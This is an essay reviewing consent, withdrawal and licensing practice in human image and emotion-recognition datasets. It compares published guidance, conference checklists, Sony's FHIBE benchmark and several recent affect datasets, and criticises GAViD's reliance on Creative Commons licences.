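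MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC disappeared from their official sites in 2019, but researchers kept using them. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its offshoots. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, which suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses across all citing papers that year. Copies remained on other sites, and neither dataset's creators had clearly told people to stop using it.

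Licences did little to limit reuse either. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of 21 online collections of models trained on the dataset kept that restriction. Other researchers had added labels for gender, race or attractiveness to the face datasets that Peng and colleagues studied. Someone could add emotion labels to old classroom or clinic footage just as easily.

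### What the main documents ask

In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) drew on these withdrawals to write detailed guidance for datasets of human images. They ask teams to state a dataset's purpose before collecting anything, so that nobody can invent one later to fit the data. Teams should also get informed consent from everyone who can be recognised. If a passer-by has not consented, the team should remove their whole body from the image, because clothes or a tattoo can identify someone whose face is blurred.

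For children, and for people whose illness or disability leaves them less able to protect themselves, Andrews and colleagues want a guardian's consent as well as the person's own assent, and the guardian cannot overrule a refusal. They also treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on the situation, so a healthy adult student is somewhat vulnerable when a teacher runs the study, and the team should protect the student from the teacher's authority.

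Withdrawing should be simple and possible without the internet. Larger projects could also have a board of participants that decides on new uses.

This guidance is an imperfect fit for affect recognition. Andrews and colleagues wrote it for datasets that test vision software for bias, and they list predicting emotion among the harmful uses of such data. They also overstate the law in places. For example, they treat any image of a face as biometric data under the GDPR, but European regulators do not.

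*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) deals directly with emotion and lists fifty considerations. Many concern questions that come before consent, such as who benefits from automating the task. Mohammad says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, though they can sometimes infer enough to be useful. Mohammad also asks researchers to consider the terms of the platform the data came from and whether people can have their information deleted. The sheet concentrates on written text, so it is less useful to a team that wants to film a hospital ward.

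For teams that use sensors, a closer match is the 2022 checklist for emotion research with wearables by Maciej Behnke and colleagues. It covers 33 risks, from upsetting participants to relying on consumer devices of doubtful accuracy, and suggests ways to reduce them. The team tried out its advice on 26 researchers and ethics committee members.

Other guidance covers how to document an existing dataset. The best-known format is the datasheet, a set of more than fifty questions about why and how a team made a dataset. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) wrote short descriptions of 226 datasets in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* because the existing documentation was often poor or scattered. Datasheets include questions about whether people consented and how they can revoke consent, but a team can fill one in correctly without having obtained consent or offered a way to revoke it.

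Some laboratories set their own rules. The MIT Media Lab promises participants in its affective computing experiments that they can have their data deleted at any time. It also offers to alert them to anything an experiment may reveal about them, which partly addresses the problem of people consenting to reveal things they do not know about themselves. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises researchers who have no ethics committee to follow the practices of one.

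### Who checks?

Conferences could enforce more of this, since researchers need them in order to publish. ACII, the main affective computing conference, has asked authors for an ethical impact statement since 2022. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper.

| Guidance | Who checks | What happens if a team ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee's conditions | The committee, before recording starts | It can refuse or stop the study |
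| Andrews and colleagues' checklist, Mohammad's sheet, Behnke's checklist | The team itself | Nothing, unless a committee or reviewer objects |
| Datasheet | Readers, and reviewers where a publisher asks for one | Usually nothing after publication |
| ACII statement | Reviewers | They can object to the paper |
| NeurIPS checklist | Reviewers, who can pass a paper to ethics reviewers | Organisers reject papers without a checklist, but a "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection |

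The NeurIPS checklist mainly requires authors to disclose what they did. One question is whether a paper gives the full instructions to participants and details of their pay. *FIKA-Bench* (2026), an image recognition test, used volunteers' photographs and paid or unpaid reviewers to check the labels, but answered "No" on the grounds that it had curated a dataset and had not run a standalone experiment. *ImmuVis* (2026), which describes a model for medical images, answered that the question does not apply because it used existing data. A paper on a pain detector trained on the shoulder videos could give the same answer, so the question may never be answered for the people in a reused dataset.

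Andrews and colleagues point out that datasets taken from the web can also escape ethics committee review altogether, because research rules often class publicly available images as low risk.

### FHIBE, a dataset built to the guidance

Sony AI, a research company, then put the guidance into practice with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which several of the people who wrote the guidance helped to create. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe it in the Nature paper *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, and researchers can use it to check whether vision software works equally well for different groups.

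Outside companies recruited people to submit photographs of themselves. Before signing the consent form, participants read that Sony would publish the images and that strangers might misuse them, for example in deepfakes. A second person in a photograph also had to sign. Sony told the recruiters not to pay people for bringing in friends. It also told them not to help anyone sign up, because the help could turn into pressure. Participants had to pass a short English test, though passing does not show that they understood the consent form.

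Recruiters had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that minimum, which may have tempted some people to consent for the money.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that participants can withdraw by writing to Sony, which checks their identity, removes their images and publishes a new version of the dataset, normally within 30 days. Sony keeps a record of everyone who downloads the dataset so it can email them to delete the old version. Participants who withdraw keep their payment. The consent form told participants that Sony cannot undo publications or software that others have already produced from the images.

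The Duke and Microsoft datasets had no such list of recipients.

Sony's checks also found many consent problems. The recruiters delivered 28,703 images, and the team rejected 5,855, about one in five, for problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 after spotting signs that the sender might not be the person pictured. When staff searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people, they found 14 online and removed them from the dataset. If the others were similar, a few dozen more may have stayed in. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay encouraged some of the fraud.

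The images cost about $308,500, and legal work, quality checks and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 per published image, or $383 per person, excluding the time of 25 staff who worked on the project for some of its two to three years.

Sony's FHIBE is a model for how to run a dataset, but its terms forbid testing emotion recognition tools on it. Sony also avoided the hardest consent questions by excluding adults whose illness or disability made them vulnerable, which a team studying pain in people with dementia cannot do.

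### Six recent affect datasets

The table compares six affect datasets from 2025 and 2026, including three from earlier sections. Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) describe the VR face dataset in *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*. They filmed the lower half of people's faces and measured muscle activity under the headset. For EMER, described in *Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined face video with eye tracking to detect emotions that a face conceals. A dash doesn't show whether a team addressed the point, since teams often do so in a form or a supplement.

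| Dataset | Who appears | What they agreed to | Who can get the data | What the team says about identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAViD | People in 321 YouTube videos | Nothing; the uploader chose an open licence | Anyone | There is no risk |
| EMER | 121 adults watching emotional videos | Informed consent, on terms based on the GDPR | Anyone, once the team releases it | – |
| VR face dataset | 20 volunteers | Written consent that covers distribution | Non-commercial researchers who sign an agreement | The data are sensitive and pseudonymised |
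| SOPHIAS | 65 students giving talks for their courses | A separate choice for each sensor | Anyone who signs an agreement, including companies | It does not call the data anonymous, and forbids identification |
| Emo-DVS | 15 participants, and people in online videos | Nothing, in the case of the online videos | Approved researchers | Part of the data is identity-sensitive |
| InterView-C | 27 people interviewed in VR | – | Researchers who sign an agreement | Head and hand movements can identify people |

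Ethics approval does not guarantee that the people in a dataset were asked for consent. Nierula's team and the GAViD team both report approval, but only Nierula's team asked the people shown in its dataset.

Withdrawal gets the least attention. The SOPHIAS team reviews each request, but the ethics statements for GAViD and the VR face dataset do not describe a way to withdraw. Separate consent for sharing is also inconsistent. The consent form for the emotion dataset MMME did not include it.

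The EMER team publishes its consent form in a supplement. But it also promises to release the data publicly, which is a lot to ask of participants because their faces will appear beside labels for feelings they may have been hiding.

Nierula and colleagues wrote a fuller ethics statement than most. It warns that results are only probabilities and rules out covert monitoring. It also discusses the EU AI Act, but calls emotion recognition in employment potentially high-risk without mentioning that the Act bans most of it.

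### GAViD and the licence that nobody filmed has signed

For *GAViD*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 5,091 five-second clips to train software that judges the mood of a group. Annotators labelled each clip with an emotion and with actions such as dancing, shouting or fighting. In one sample, a boss scolds an employee in an office.

The team argues that it had the right to use the videos. It took only YouTube videos under the Creative Commons licence CC BY, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work for any purpose if they credit the creator. YouTube's terms allow such reuse. The team says it checked the clips for private information and removed details such as names and addresses. It kept faces because research on group emotion needs them. An ethics committee approved the plan.

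This reasoning deals with copyright, which belongs to whoever made the video. Suppose someone films an office party and uploads it under an open licence. A colleague crying in the background owns none of the copyright and has agreed to nothing. CC BY explicitly does not license privacy or publicity rights. The uploader also cannot revoke the licence, whereas a participant can normally withdraw consent. Andrews and colleagues call this mistake the "Creative Commons loophole".

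Even people who upload videos of themselves have agreed only to let others reuse the footage, and nobody has told them that annotators will label their emotions. GAViD also includes only videos with at least two people, so a clip will often show someone who did not choose the video's licence.

The team wrongly claims that there is no risk of identifying anyone. It kept only clips in which the faces were clearly detectable, and such clips are well suited to a face search engine. The paper's ethics section does not mention children.

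Its limits on use are weak too. The team forbids surveillance, profiling and commercial use, but releases the dataset under CC BY, which allows commercial use, so a company could cite the licence to justify ignoring the ban on commercial use.

GAViD adds emotion labels to public videos and keeps permanent copies, so if an uploader deletes the original from YouTube, the clip stays in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues could reply that the videos were already public and that nobody can track down everyone in a crowd. That is a fair defence of watching the videos, but it doesn't address the labels or the copies. The team could have published links and labels instead of clips, so that deleting a video would also remove it from future downloads. Some links would break over time, and later researchers could not repeat earlier experiments exactly, but people would keep some control.

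### How often do datasets mention consent?

The nearest thing to an audit is Xiang and colleagues' comparison of FHIBE with 27 other image datasets used to test for bias. The datasets' creators mention consent for only four of the 27, and had withdrawn seven. For two of the four, they do not explain how they obtained consent. For a third, Dollar Street, they do not say that they collected the images for use in AI.

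These figures come from a paper that introduces a rival dataset and so had reason to stress the weaknesses of the others. They cover general image datasets, and no one seems to have made a similar count for affect datasets. Consent is probably more common there, because anyone who fits a sensor to a person has to ask first. Web video is the exception, as GAViD and Emo-DVS illustrate.

### Do strict rules favour rich laboratories?

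Few universities could spend $750,000 on 10,000 photographs. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that managing consent could be a considerable burden for small research groups, and suggest that groups pool their resources. They also propose that conferences accept datasets based on their plans, before collection starts, so that teams don't pay for careful work they then can't publish.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* warns that developers who cannot find ethically sourced data sometimes give up on checking for bias. If consent rules left researchers without test data, they might not notice when emotion software misjudges older or darker-skinned people.

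Data collected with consent can be less diverse in some ways and more diverse in others. Xiang and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different images would be as varied as the dataset. FHIBE scored 70, against 86 to 151 for three datasets taken from the web. People in FHIBE's photographs are usually close to the camera and near the centre, which makes the images more alike. But paying people to take part reached regions that the web datasets largely miss. Africa accounts for 45% of FHIBE's images, compared with 3% or less in each web dataset.

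The objection is stronger for affect data, because people who agree to take part often perform emotions. Participants in the VR study copied expressions from photographs, whereas GAViD contains arguments and celebrations not staged for researchers. But taking clips from the web still yielded few examples of distress. Only 56 of GAViD's 5,091 clips show fear and 201 show sadness, perhaps because people seldom upload such moments or choose an open licence for them.

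Cost is a strong argument against applying FHIBE's procedures to millions of images, but a much weaker one for most affect datasets, which involve a few dozen people who come to a laboratory and sign a form anyway. The K-EmoCon team included a separate question about release. Publishing a blank consent form and keeping a list of everyone who receives the data would add a few hours of work. Answering withdrawal requests is the main lasting expense, because someone has to do it for as long as the data are available, often after the project's funding has ended.
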